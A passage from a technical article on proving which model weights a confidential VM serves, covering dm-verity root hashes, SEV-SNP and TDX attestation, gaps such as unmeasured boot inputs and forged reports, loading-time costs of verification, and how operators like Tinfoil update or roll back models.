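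M also has to cover the boot program, or the host could replace it with one that skips the comparison. If the program is in the initrd, the measurement covers it directly. If it is on the VM's main disk, the command line must also include that disk's dm-verity root hash. Confer, an AI service that also uses vLLM, builds its VM image this way.

Tinfoil's blog post from February 2026, updated in June, puts the root hash R itself on the kernel command line, while its documentation puts F there and R in the configuration file. The documentation describes the current design. Tinfoil's instructions for new deployments ask for R in the configuration file, and the July release of Modelwrap derives the salt from the model name stored beside R. Both designs tie R to M, but the current one also relies on the code that performs the comparison with F.

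The extra step makes room for more settings, because Linux on ordinary PC and server processors limits the kernel command line to about 2,000 characters and Gemma's identifying string alone takes 113. The file also has to hold container hashes and the inference server's start command, which matter to the customer almost as much as the weights.

### How AMD and Intel record the boot

With AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor hashes the VM's initial memory into one 48-byte launch measurement. That memory holds the firmware but not yet the kernel, so the software that launches the VM writes hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line into a reserved part of the firmware's memory before the processor measures it. The firmware later checks all three against these hashes and refuses to boot if any differ.

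Not every firmware build supports kernel hashes, the feature that includes the command line in the launch measurement. NVIDIA's *CVM Base Image and Binary Building* calls for a build that does. Without this feature, the host could pass a different command line, and therefore a different root hash, without changing the launch measurement.

Intel's TDX spreads the record over several 48-byte registers. Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images*, which documents a computing service built on TDX, gives the contents of three of them:

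| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The boot firmware |
| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware that the host provides |
| RTMR1 | The kernel |
| RTMR2 | The initrd and the kernel command line |
| RTMR3 | Whatever software in the VM adds |

The processor fixes MRTD when the VM starts. The other four are run-time measurement registers, which software in the VM can extend but not overwrite:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the new item)

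The final value depends on every item and on their order, so software cannot remove an item afterwards. Which register each item goes into is partly a convention. zkSecurity (2025), which audited dstack, an open-source system for running containers under TDX, lists the initrd under RTMR1 instead.

On TDX, the root hash reaches the report through RTMR2. Tinfoil's combined format for the two processors has one value for AMD and two for Intel (RTMR1 and RTMR2), and hardware measurements have a separate format. The customer's software has to check MRTD as well as RTMR1 and RTMR2, because the firmware makes the first entries in those two registers, and malicious firmware could enter the expected hashes and boot something else.

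Customers can calculate reference values without the hardware. zkSecurity describes a dstack tool that calculates the expected TDX register values on any machine, and slides from a FOSDEM talk list one that does the same for SEV-SNP. The slides add that the customer must be able to rebuild or supply the firmware. Otherwise, the customer can only tell that the measurement hasn't changed since last time.

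### Other places to put the root hash

An operator protecting only one model can put its root hash directly on the kernel command line. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel can take all of dm-verity's settings from there if something verifies the command line. The operator then needs no configuration file or code to compare it.

The root hash can also go in a file inside the initrd. Each model then needs its own initrd, and a customer has to unpack the initrd to find the hash. This approach suits a service that always runs the same model.

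Both processors also have a field that the host fills in at launch and nobody can change afterwards. AMD's HOST_DATA holds 32 bytes and Intel's MRCONFIGID holds 48, so a root hash fits in either. The field only records a value unless measured code in the VM acts on it. For example, dstack's setup fails if MRCONFIGID contains a value that doesn't match the hash of the application settings.

All of these methods fix the root hash before the VM starts. A register that software extends after boot works differently, because it records which root hash the VM used. One running VM can then load several models in turn, and each leaves an entry. The customer needs a report made after the model was mounted, along with the log of entries, to recompute the register's value. (Some services hash the weights themselves into such a register.)

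On TDX, software in the VM can record the root hash in RTMR3. Tinfoil leaves this register empty, while dstack adds the application's identifier and the hash of its settings before requesting any secret keys. dstack also lets applications add their own entries, so it first writes a marker called boot-mr-done, and a reader of the log can ignore any claim about startup that comes after it. An entry shows only that some software in the VM wrote it. A program with sufficient privileges could record the right root hash and mount something else, so the customer still has to trust the measured code.

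SEV-SNP has no register that software can extend after launch, so an AMD machine needs a TPM, a security chip with registers that work much like RTMRs. In a VM, the TPM is usually a program that emulates the chip, and it has to run where the host cannot alter it.

Linux has two ready-made ways to record dm-verity volumes in a TPM. The first uses IMA. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-ima* gives a one-line policy that makes IMA log every table the device mapper loads and every time someone activates, renames or removes a virtual disk. An administrator who replaced the mapping for a model's disk would leave an entry in this log. Mounting an ordinary folder over the model's directory would leave no entry, because it does not involve the device mapper.

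The second comes from systemd. Version 260 added a TPM register named "verity". According to the systemd documentation, systemd records a volume's name, root hash and signing keys there before the volume becomes active, so no program can read from the volume before the entry exists. Because the register is an area of TPM storage, software could delete and recreate it. systemd therefore allows the first write only during early startup, which stops anyone from starting a clean record later. A boot program that calls veritysetup directly instead of through systemd leaves no entry.

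systemd's entry leaves out the length of the volume, without which the root hash is ambiguous. IMA's entry includes it, and for the Gemma pack it would be 122,223,992 sectors of 512 bytes.

| Place | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | What measured code must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Launch measurement | RTMR2 | Open the volume with that root hash |
| Configuration file | Launch measurement, through F | RTMR2, through F | Compare the file with F, then open the volume |
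| Initrd | Launch measurement | RTMR2 in most descriptions | Open the volume with that root hash |
| Launch field | HOST_DATA | MRCONFIGID | Compare the field with the settings |
| Register extended later | Needs a TPM | RTMR3 or a TPM | Record the root hash before the mount |

The kernel can also require a signature on the root hash, but then the measured settings identify the holder of the signing key, who chooses the model.

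### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that whatever the VM reads through the dm-verity mount matches the root hash. But the VM also has other sources of data, and the report alone doesn't show what the inference server does with the weights after reading them. That depends on code and settings that M covers, but someone still has to inspect them.

**Loading weights from elsewhere.** The start command in Tinfoil's example points vLLM to a directory whose name contains Gemma's root hash, so a customer can see if it points somewhere else. The inspector must also rule out other copies. The container image could include a second set of weights, but the configuration file identifies the image by its hash, so the inspector can examine that exact image. The container cannot download weights without network access, and according to Tinfoil, it has none unless the configuration file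 grants it. The file should also attach no writable volumes to the server, because the attestation does not cover their contents. The example gives the server 2.5 GB of scratch space in memory, which is far too small for Gemma 4 31B but large enough for an adapter or a small model.

The server could change the weights after loading them, by applying an adapter or editing them in GPU memory. Some changes, such as quantization, are visible in the start options. To find the others, an inspector has to search the server's code for functions that modify a loaded model and check who can call them. vLLM, for example, can load adapters on request if the operator enables that feature. Tinfoil's example configuration lists three paths for the VM's reverse proxy (the program that receives outside requests): chat, the model list and a health check. An inspector should confirm that the proxy blocks everything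 else.

Some model files can contain code as well as numbers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), a security audit by Trail of Bits, found that Meta's system stored models as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. A root hash can show whether such a file has changed, but not whether it is safe, so an inspector has to review the file as code or insist on a format such as safetensors.

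A request may reach a different model from the one it names, because the name is only a label. In Tinfoil's example, a start option sets vLLM's model name to gemma-4-31b-it, and vLLM would accept that option with any weights. A proxy in front of the server could also forward some requests to a different machine.

Tinfoil's shared service puts a router, which runs in its own confidential VM, between the customer and the model's VM. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's VM before forwarding anything. The router's program has a fixed list matching each model name to a public repository of settings. Tinfoil's ordinary servers supply only the addresses of candidate machines, so they cannot redirect Gemma requests to a VM built from another repository.

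The list fixes the repository but not the root hash. For each model, the router accepts the latest release in the repository, so Tinfoil could release a configuration with different weights without changing the router's measurement. The change would appear in the public log, but a customer who verified only the router would not notice it. The customer can query the router over the verified connection for the release each model VM is running, then read the root hash in that release. Each response also names the VM that produced it. A customer who needs one exact model should repeat this check regularly, or connect directly to a VM and accept only one measurement.

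### Boot inputs that the measurement misses

A confidential VM's host supplies more than the kernel and disk, and any input left out of the measurement can undermine the measured parts. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two such flaws in Meta's system, which processes WhatsApp messages with AI in confidential VMs. An insider could have used environment variables, which the VM read after measurement, to run unapproved code while the VM still produced a valid attestation report. A malicious host could have used ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system, to reach protected memory.

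Either flaw would let an attacker alter a model after dm-verity had checked it. Meta now restricts what the variables may contain, and a custom bootloader verifies the ACPI tables. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. The remaining eight were minor.

Intel and AMD differ in how they handle ACPI tables. TDX measures them into RTMR0, according to Secret Network, which runs a confidential VM service. The FOSDEM slides list them among the data that the host supplies in addition to the firmware, and Meta's AMD system left them unmeasured. The TDX measurement protects the customer only if their software has the correct RTMR0 value to compare against. That value is harder to maintain than a reference value for the kernel because RTMR0 changes with the VM's virtual hardware.

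dstack shows how easily an operator could put a root hash in the wrong place. Its VM reads several settings files from a folder that the host controls. The startup code records the hash of the main application file in RTMR3, but the entries that zkSecurity lists do not include the file for user settings. A root hash in the main file would have protection, while the host could change one in the user settings without any effect on the report. zkSecurity also found a host management agent in the production image and a firmware build that trusted the host's software. The developers addressed the findings in version 0.5.3.

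Trail of Bits recommends testing with wrong inputs, because ordinary tests only show that a correct system starts. For a model server, a tester could change one byte of the configuration file, damage one block of the pack, supply the wrong root hash, and add an unexpected environment variable. Each change should cause a failure at the expected link, and if the server starts anyway, its chain has a gap.

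### Forged and reused reports

The whole chain relies on signed reports being available only to genuine, protected VMs. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines (The Hacker News, 2025). According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

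Someone with such a key could sign a report containing the measurement a customer expects, then serve any weights from an ordinary machine. The correct root hash would appear in the public configuration file, but no kernel would enforce it. The Hacker News reports that the stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, so the GPU check in the boot sequence does not help.

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks out of scope for these features, and AMD plans no firmware update. The practical defense is to accept reports only from particular processors in buildings with good physical security. Meta added controls on which processors its system trusts and publishes the identities of approved hosts in an external log. This helps against an outsider with a key stolen from another machine, but it helps less if a customer suspects the operator, since the operator or its data center has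 physical access to the approved machines.

Updates can block attacks on the processor's firmware if customers reject machines that lack them. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's software relied on the patch level in the attestation report, which compromised firmware could falsify. The software now reads the level from a certificate signed by AMD and enforces a minimum.

An attacker who steals a VM's connection key once can keep presenting that VM's genuine old report from their own server. Meta prevented this by including a random value from each customer connection in the report. Tinfoil's report format contains the VM's public keys but lists no such value, and Tinfoil's proxies can store reports and send them to many customers. Tinfoil's protection therefore depends on the private key never leaving the VM and on how soon the customer's software stops accepting an old report.

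## What verification costs when loading large models

Each version of a model has to be packed once, and its hash tree takes up some disk space. After that, verification uses only the processor time the kernel spends hashing weights as it reads them from disk, mostly at startup. dm-verity does no further checking once a GPU server has copied the weights into GPU memory.

### Tinfoil's benchmark

Tinfoil benchmarked Modelwrap on three models:

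| Model | Size | Time to pack | Packing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

Writing the EROFS image and computing hashes took most of the packing time, so the figures probably exclude the download. The hash tree for Kimi K2 took up about 4.4 GB, the usual 0.8% of the data size.

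Tinfoil measured loading by reading all the model files with an empty page cache. On a fast NVMe drive, this took about 80% longer with verification than without it.

Tinfoil doesn't report the drive, processor, number of cores or kernel version, or whether the test ran in a confidential VM, all of which affect the result. The test also covered only reading the files. A real server also has to copy the weights to the GPU, and it may read them through a memory mapping, which can be slower than reading each file from start to finish.

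The test overstates the verification work in one respect, because an inference server loads only one copy of the model and the kernel checks only what the server reads. A single copy of GPT-OSS-120B takes up roughly 65 GB, because most of its weights use about four bits each. The pack is nearly three times that size, probably because the Hugging Face repository also holds the model in other formats.

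### Where the time goes

SHA-256 hashing on one core is much slower than reading from a modern drive. In *CVM-Store*, Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel's SHA-256 implementation at 0.98 GB/s in a confidential VM, apparently on one core, using 4,096-byte blocks. It ran at 1.03 GB/s on the same machine without virtualization, so memory encryption barely slows the hashing. Their drive could deliver more than 13 GB/s.

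Several cores can share the hashing if several requests are in progress, but dm-verity hashes the blocks of any one request in order, in a single worker thread. If a program waits for each read to finish before starting the next, and the kernel doesn't read ahead, only one core hashes at a time.

The worker thread also needs the hash blocks. dm-verity requests them at the same time as the data, so in a sequential read they are usually in memory when the data arrives. After a jump to a new part of the file, the data may arrive first and have to wait for the hash blocks.

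In a confidential VM, the processor must also copy everything out of the memory shared with the host. Sommer and colleagues measured the combined effect on an AMD SEV-SNP server:

| Protection | Ordinary VM, GB/s | Confidential VM, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 | 6.56 |
| AES-XTS encryption | 10.33 | 4.10 |
| AES-XTS with SHA-256 check values | 5.94 | 4.11 |
| dm-verity | 3.42 | 2.53 |

In the confidential VM, reading with dm-verity took 2.6 times as long as reading without it, a much larger penalty than Tinfoil's 80%. The VMs ran Linux 6.17, which lacks an important improvement to dm-verity's hashing, described below.

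Hashing speed alone doesn't explain the dm-verity result, because encryption with SHA-256 check values also hashes all the data and was faster. The VM's processors were busy only about half the time during the dm-verity test. They may have been waiting for hash blocks, or too few of them may have been sharing the work.

Loading an encrypted model pack requires both AES-XTS decryption and dm-verity verification. Sommer and colleagues did not test that combination, but it is almost certainly no faster than dm-verity alone.

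*CVM-Store* also shows that verification can add much less time. The storage system that Sommer and colleagues built decrypts and checks some data while the drive delivers more. All its protections together added less than 1% to the running time of their test, while a version without this overlap took 70% to 76% longer. The system uses a faster cipher than AES-XTS and bypasses the kernel's disk code, so an inference server would need changes to use it.

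How much a confidential VM slows unverified reads depends on the test. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) reports 4 KB sequential reads at 61% of the physical machine's speed in an ordinary VM and 57% in a confidential one. Random reads fell to 27% in both. Virtualization caused most of that loss. Sommer and colleagues, by contrast, saw throughput halve when they switched to a confidential VM. Request size may explain the difference, since the fixed overhead of each request matters most for small reads, while the time spent copying data matters most for large ones.

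### A simple model of loading time

Let S be the size of the weights, D the speed at which the VM can read the disk, and H the combined hashing speed of the cores that share the work. If the kernel has to finish hashing each part before the disk starts on the next, the two times add up:

T = S/D + S/H

If the kernel hashes one part while the disk delivers the next, the slower of the two determines the loading time:

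T = max(S/D, S/H)

Suppose a server loads 554 GB from a disk that delivers 7 GB/s, and each core hashes 1 GB/s. Reading without verification takes 79 seconds.

| Cores hashing | Hashing time | Total in sequence | Total if overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 554 s | 633 s | 554 s |
| 4 | 139 s | 218 s | 139 s |
| 8 | 69 s | 148 s | 79 s |
| 16 | 35 s | 114 s | 79 s |

With eight cores, loading takes 88% longer if reading and hashing happen in sequence, and no longer if they overlap perfectly. Real systems fall in between. Tinfoil's 80% figure could come from a machine with ample hashing capacity but little overlap, or from one with good overlap but too few cores doing the hashing.

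The measurements by Sommer and colleagues suggest that hashing time mostly adds to reading time rather than overlapping with it. Verification with dm-verity added a similar amount of time in both VMs, about 0.22 seconds per gigabyte in the ordinary one and 0.24 in the confidential one. If the overlap had been perfect and hashing had been the bottleneck, both VMs would have read at nearly the same speed, because they hash at nearly the same speed. At the measured rates, a confidential VM would need 84 seconds to read 554 GB without verification and 219 seconds with it. The 62.6 GB Gemma pack would take about 25 seconds instead of 10.

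A slower disk makes verification less noticeable. At 1 GB/s, reading 554 GB takes more than nine minutes, and hashing on eight cores would add 69 seconds, or 12.5%, if it didn't overlap with the reads.

### Hashing two blocks at once

SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte pieces, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a processor working on a single hash leaves some of its circuits idle. Many processors can compute two hashes in nearly the time of one if the program alternates between the instructions for each, as Biggers (2025) explains in *[PATCH v2 1/6] lib/crypto*. This technique suits dm-verity and fs-verity because they usually have many blocks of equal size to hash.

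The benefit varies widely between processors. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH v8 3/7] crypto*, gives these increases in hashing speed for 4,096-byte inputs:

| Processor | Increase |
|---|---|
| Intel Ice Lake (server) | 4% |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids | 38% |
| AMD Zen 1 | 84% |
| AMD Zen 4 | 98% |
| AMD Zen 5 | 64% |

AMD's processors gain more because they can run several SHA-256 instructions at the same time, while Intel's mostly can't. This change should therefore help SEV-SNP servers more than TDX servers. Intel processors reportedly hash fastest with a different method that computes 16 hashes together, but Biggers considers it impractical in the kernel.

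Faster hashing speeds up loading by a smaller factor, because reading from disk and copying take as long as before. Biggers saw roughly 35% more throughput on cold reads, both with fs-verity in *[PATCH v2 6/6] fsverity* (2025) and with dm-verity in *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity* (2025). He warns that this figure is hard to measure because it "jumps around a lot". If hashing became twice as fast and throughput rose by 35%, hashing must have taken about half of the original reading time.

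The new code handles only data blocks, which account for more than 99% of the hashes in a large model. fs-verity does not use it to build trees, so protecting a newly downloaded file takes as long as before.

fs-verity has had the change since Linux 6.18, the version for which Biggers accepted it in *[PATCH v2 0/6] Optimize fsverity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing*. dm-verity followed in Linux 6.19. Tinfoil's post, last updated in June 2026, says the company plans to use the new version soon, so its benchmark presumably ran on an older kernel. If Tinfoil's servers gained the same 35%, the extra loading time would fall from 80% to about 33%.

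Biggers (2024), in *[PATCH v5 13/15] dm-verity*, had already removed some overhead from dm-verity's hashing. The kernel used to start a new hash for each block, then add the salt and the data in separate calls. After the patch, it processes the salt once and starts every block from the saved result, so the salt adds almost no time. Together with a simpler interface to the hashing code, this change made block hashing about 15% faster on x86 processors and 5% faster on Arm.

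### Fetching hash blocks earlier

fs-verity had a further delay that dm-verity did not. It began reading hash blocks only after the data had arrived, so the kernel often had to wait for the disk twice. It fetched extra level 0 blocks during sequential reads to make this happen less often, but Hellwig (2026), in *[PATCH 6/6] fsverity*, called the result "still fairly ineffective".

Hellwig's patch starts reading the hash blocks when the kernel requests the data. In his test VM, this raised the speed of sequential 64 KB reads from 2.4–2.6 GB/s to 3.5–3.9 GB/s. Reading a 554 GB model at those speeds would take about 150 seconds instead of 220. He expected scattered reads to gain even more but gave no measurements for them, and he did not describe the VM's hardware.

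Biggers (2026), in *[GIT PULL] fsverity updates for 7.0*, submitted the change for Linux 7.0. A server with an older kernel could have fs-verity's faster hashing without the earlier fetching, so benchmark results need to include the exact kernel version.

dm-verity also lets an administrator change how many hash bytes it fetches at a time, through a kernel module setting called `prefetch_cluster`. The default already suits a server that reads files in order, but a smaller value could reduce wasted reading for a program that jumps around.

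### How the loader reads the weights

Loading speed depends heavily on whether the inference server makes large sequential reads or triggers scattered page faults. In a large sequential read, the kernel can keep many requests in progress, spread the hashing over several cores and use each hash block for 128 data blocks. A page fault stops the thread until the page is ready. Reading ahead helps if the next access is nearby, but does little if accesses are unpredictable.

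According to NVIDIA, the usual memory-mapping loader for safetensors files loads weights onto a GPU by creating an empty tensor and then copying the data into it. The copy causes page faults, which occur in order within a large tensor, so the kernel can read ahead. Even so, a single thread tends to leave the drive and most of the cores idle.

NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* gives an extreme example, although it involves network storage without verification. Two eight-GPU servers took 76 minutes to load Kimi-K2.7-Code, a 554 GiB (595 GB) model, with vLLM's default loader. Switching to a loader with 16 parallel reading threads per GPU process and spreading the files over four storage volumes cut this to just over five minutes. NVIDIA credits the new loader with most of the improvement.

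NVIDIA also read one file from that storage with different request sizes. Throughput was 228 MB/s with 128 KiB requests and 1.6 GB/s with 16 MiB requests. The gap should be smaller on a local drive, because each request takes less time.

An operator can therefore gain more by changing the loader than they lose to verification. vLLM has several options:

| Setting | How vLLM reads the weights | Consequence with dm-verity |
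|---|---|---|
| Default, or `lazy` | Maps the files and reads parts on demand | Threads may wait for both the disk and the hashing |
| `eager` | Reads each whole file into memory before loading it | Large sequential reads, but more memory in use |
| `prefetch` | Several threads read the files into the page cache first | More cores can hash, if the cache has enough room |
| `runai_streamer` | Several threads make reads in parallel | More cores can hash |
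| `instanttensor` | Makes direct reads and fetches data ahead of time | No cached copy, so a second read needs a second check |

The first three rows are values of the option `safetensors_load_strategy`, and the last two are values of `load_format`. For `prefetch`, the operator can also set the number of threads and the size of each read.

By default, vLLM prefetches weights when it detects a network filesystem and the model fits within 90% of available memory. A model pack appears as a local EROFS filesystem, so the operator has to request prefetching even when the underlying disk is remote and slow.

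Prefetching can add work when memory is short. Tinfoil's example configuration for Gemma gives the VM 64 GiB of memory, or about 69 GB, for a pack of 62.6 GB. The operating system and the inference server need some of the remaining memory. If the kernel drops prefetched pages before the server copies them to the GPU, it will have to read and hash them again. A loader that reads in parallel without first filling the page cache is safer on such a machine.

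Linux has a read-ahead setting for each disk, often 128 KiB by default. An operator who keeps the memory-mapped loader can raise it to several megabytes so that each page fault brings in more data. They have to change it on the virtual disk that dm-verity presents, because the filesystem reads from that disk. If the value is too large and the program reads from scattered parts of the file, time is wasted loading data the program doesn't need.

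In a confidential VM, parallel reads matter even without verification. In tests by Sommer and colleagues, one thread reading large files from an ordinary ext4 filesystem reached only about 30% of the drive's speed, while eight threads reached over 80% on 1 MB reads. dm-verity adds to the time a single thread spends waiting.

### Copying to the GPU and starting the server

On a server with confidential GPUs, the weights also have to cross an encrypted connection from the VM to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's driver encrypts them with AES-GCM and passes them through its own bounce buffers. These are separate from the buffers the VM uses for disk reads. Each transfer has a fixed overhead as well as an overhead per byte, so loading takes longer when the loader sends many small tensors one at a time.

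*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that, with confidential computing on, loading GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds with the default loader, on hardware that could move the same data in well under a minute. A program with one CUDA context, roughly one connection to the GPU, got only a fifth of the normal transfer speed. With 24 contexts, it got 60% to 70%.

Verification would add little to a load that takes 287 seconds. Measurements by Sommer and colleagues imply a rate of 0.24 seconds per gigabyte, so checking 65 GB would take about 16 seconds, or 6% of the load time. This estimate combines results from two different machines. If an operator fixed the GPU transfer, those 16 seconds would be a much larger share of the total.

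The slow transfers are also harder to overlap with other work. A program can normally start a copy to the GPU and prepare the next tensor in the meantime. *The Serialized Bridge* found that with confidential computing on, the same call blocks the program's thread until the copy finishes. The kernel can still read ahead in the background, but a loader needs separate threads for reading and copying to overlap them fully.

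Before it can answer requests, vLLM also compiles parts of the model, prepares the GPU's work in advance and runs a warm-up. In a Microsoft test, the whole startup took about 176 seconds, excluding the container image download. Verification slows only the reading of the weights. Tinfoil's example allows a server 30 minutes to respond before counting it as unhealthy, so an extra minute or two would not cause a restart.

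Operators who start servers only occasionally will hardly notice the delay. It matters more to a service that starts new servers when demand rises, or that loads a different model for each customer, because somebody may be waiting for the load to finish.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* provides some independent evidence on loading time and later request speed, although its loader checks the hashes itself instead of using dm-verity. Loading took a median of 6.17 seconds with the check and 5.62 seconds without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The machine had already read the files during startup, so neither figure measures a cold read. After loading, requests took 0.14% longer inside the service, which was also within the margin of error.

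## Changing the model means changing the root hash

An operator has to repeat the loading process whenever the model changes. The new version has a different root hash, which is part of the measured settings, and nobody can change those settings while the VM runs. The operator therefore has to start a new VM, and customers need a new reference value.

### What an edit does to the tree

Suppose someone changes one byte in data block 1,000,000 of the Gemma pack and rebuilds the tree with the same salt. These parts of the pack change:

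| Block | What changes in it |
|---|---|
| Data block 1,000,000 | The edited byte |
| Level 0, block 7,812 | The hash in slot 64 |
| Level 1, block 61 | The hash in slot 4 |
| Level 2, block 0 | The hash in slot 61 |
| T, the top block | The hash in slot 0 |

Editing one byte changes at most 129 bytes of the 63 GB pack (that byte and four 32-byte hashes), but the root hash changes completely.

Real updates usually change a file's length, which changes many more hashes than an edit that keeps the length the same. For example, a developer might add a paragraph to the chat template, so that the file needs one more block. If the image stores the template before the weights, all the weights shift by one block. Each shifted block keeps the same hash, because dm-verity doesn't hash a block's position, but that hash moves to the next slot. Every level 0 block from there on then holds a different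 set of hashes, so nearly all the hashes above level 0 change too. If the index at the start of a weight file grows by a few bytes, the numbers after it also shift relative to the block boundaries, which changes the hashes of the data blocks.

Tinfoil's Modelwrap uses a new salt for each commit, so even a tiny update changes every hash in the tree. Finding out what changed therefore requires comparing the files rather than the hash trees.

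### Replacing a model at Tinfoil

Tinfoil's update procedure has five steps:

1. **Pack the new commit.** The command `tinfoil model update google/gemma-4-31B-it --host gpu-host-1 --wait` finds the latest commit, downloads the files that changed and builds a new pack on the host. It then prints the new settings.
2. **Edit the configuration file.** The operator replaces the `repo` and `mpk` values. In Tinfoil's example, the path in vLLM's start command also contains the root hash, so it has to change as well. If the operator restricts the model to named containers, the path contains the model's name instead and can stay the same.
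3. **Publish a release.** One automated job on GitHub creates a version tag, and a second calculates the new measurements, signs them and publishes them. A tag alone is not enough to deploy.
4. **Deploy the release.** Running VMs stay on the old version until the operator selects the new one.
5. **Delete the old pack.** Tinfoil refuses to do this while the configuration of any instance on that host still refers to it.

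The download cache shortens the first step, but Modelwrap still writes and hashes the whole image again. At the speeds Tinfoil measured for larger models, that would take about a minute and a half for Gemma. The host also needs room for both packs until the operator deletes the old one.

Tinfoil uses one VM image for many models, so the image stays the same when the model changes. On an Intel machine, a new model therefore changes only RTMR2, the register that covers the kernel command line. On an AMD machine, the single launch measurement changes completely.

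In the first step, a job on the host produces the new root hash, but the rest of the design treats the host as a possible attacker. A malicious host could pack altered weights and report their root hash, which the operator would publish. Rebuilding the pack on another machine before the release would expose the altered weights.

Every update starts a new VM, but the service does not always go offline. Tinfoil's *Updating* describes two methods. In the one for VMs with one GPU and no persistent volumes, the new version starts beside the old one and takes over traffic once it passes its health checks. If it fails them, the old version keeps running. Tinfoil refuses the update if the same host has no free GPU for the new version.

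A model that uses all eight GPUs leaves no room for a second copy, so Tinfoil stops the old VM before starting the new one. The service is then down while the new VM boots and loads its weights, which takes several minutes for a model as large as Kimi K2. The operator cannot cancel the update once the old VM has stopped, and a failed update leaves the service down until somebody deploys it again.

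### What customers see during a rollout

While two versions are running, some customers may reach a VM with the old measurement and others a VM with the new one. Whether their software accepts both depends on how they name the release they trust. Tinfoil's newest verification format, which is still in beta, allows these choices:

| What the customer specifies | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
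| A repository | Any release from it with a current freshness witness |
| A repository and a version tag | That version only |
| A repository and a digest | The release file with exactly that hash |

A freshness witness is a dated record for a release, and the software accepts the record for seven days by default. During the rollout, a customer who names only the repository can connect to both the old and the new VM without changing anything. A customer who names a version or a digest gets an error after the switch, and can inspect the new configuration before deciding whether to accept it.

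The digest identifies a release rather than a set of weights. Giving the VM more memory changes the digest but not the root hash, so a customer who cares only about the weights should compare the `mpk` values of the two releases.

Version 0.12.3 of Tinfoil's command-line tool is stricter. It fetches the repository's latest release and compares the VM only with that release, so only one reference value is valid at a time. By default, Tinfoil marks a release as the latest after it starts serving traffic. A customer who connects to the new version before it is marked could see a mismatch, and any VM still running the old version after that fails the check.

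Tinfoil's router, which also accepts only the latest release, repeats its check periodically. After an update, it stops sending requests to VMs that still run the old version, and customers of the shared service see no error.

Operators who encrypt their weights also have to update the key service's list of approved versions. In Tinfoil's *Private secrets*, the service releases a key only to an approved combination of repository, version tag and web domain. The operator adds an entry for the new version before deploying it, and keeps the old entry for as long as the old version may need to boot. The service reads the list only when it starts, so the operator has to restart it after changing the list.

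### Withdrawn models and rollback

Suppose a developer withdraws a model after finding a hidden instruction in its chat template. A host that kept the old pack can still start a VM from that release, because the pack's blocks match its root hash and the old configuration and its signed measurements are still public. The hardware, the kernel and the signature checks will all accept it.

dm-verity rejects old blocks under the new root hash, but it has no way of knowing that a newer root hash exists. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a similar problem with out-of-date data in encrypted storage.

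Refusing a withdrawn model therefore requires a rule outside the hash tree. The simplest rule is that customers accept only a release they have chosen, but then each customer has to hear about the withdrawal. Accepting only the latest release avoids that, provided the customer's software learns which release is the latest. Tinfoil's caching proxies can withhold a new release, although they cannot forge one.

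Freshness witnesses limit how long that trick works. Tinfoil publishes them automatically for the latest release of each repository it deploys. If it stops issuing them for the withdrawn release, customers' software will reject that release within about a week. But Tinfoil could keep renewing them, so they protect customers less against Tinfoil itself than against someone who controls only the machine.

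Turnkey's *Securing stateless systems against downgrade attacks* describes a similar age limit. Secure enclaves approve or refuse requests according to stored policies, and they reject policies above a maximum age. An age limit always leaves a window in which recently replaced data still passes. A shorter limit narrows the window, but the service then fails sooner if renewals stop.

For encrypted weights, the developer can remove the old version from the key service's list. A VM that boots from the old release then gets no key and cannot read the model. This does not stop a VM that already has the key.

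Operators also roll back for good reasons, such as a new version that performs badly. At Tinfoil, they select an older tag and go through the usual update. They can rebuild a deleted pack with the same root hash as long as Hugging Face still has the commit. But the router would ignore the older VM unless Tinfoil also marked the old release as the latest. Publishing a new release with the old `repo` and `mpk` values would avoid that problem and leave a public record of the decision.

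A rollback does not restore the contents of persistent volumes. An adapter stored on one would stay at its newer version and might not work with the older model.

### Cheaper updates

An operator can divide the model into separate volumes, let versions share files, or have the kernel accept any root hash with a trusted signature. They save different things when, for example, a company replaces a 200 MB adapter for Gemma:

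| Method | What someone has to prepare | New measurement? | What the measurement identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pack for everything | A pack of about 63 GB | Yes | The model and adapter |
| Separate volumes | A pack of about 200 MB | Yes | The model and adapter |
| Shared files under fs-verity | The adapter's files and a new list of digests | Yes | The model and adapter, if the settings include the list's hash |
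| Signed root hashes | A pack and a signature | No | The trusted signing keys |

**Separate volumes.** The `models` field in Tinfoil's configuration file is a list, so the base model and the adapter can each have their own pack and root hash. Replacing the adapter then does not change the base model's 63 GB pack. Customers can see that the base model's root hash is the same, so an auditor who has already examined the base model can concentrate on the adapter. The update still needs a new VM, which has to read all the base weights again.

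The configuration file, not either root hash, determines which adapter goes with which model, because it lists both root hashes and contains the start command that combines the model and adapter. If an operator put the two root hashes in separately approved files, the host could pair a new model with an old adapter.

The same approach works for a tokenizer, but developers usually publish it in the same repository as the weights, so the operator would have to move it to another repository or pack it from a local folder. A customer then couldn't check everything by rebuilding one pack from Google's repository.

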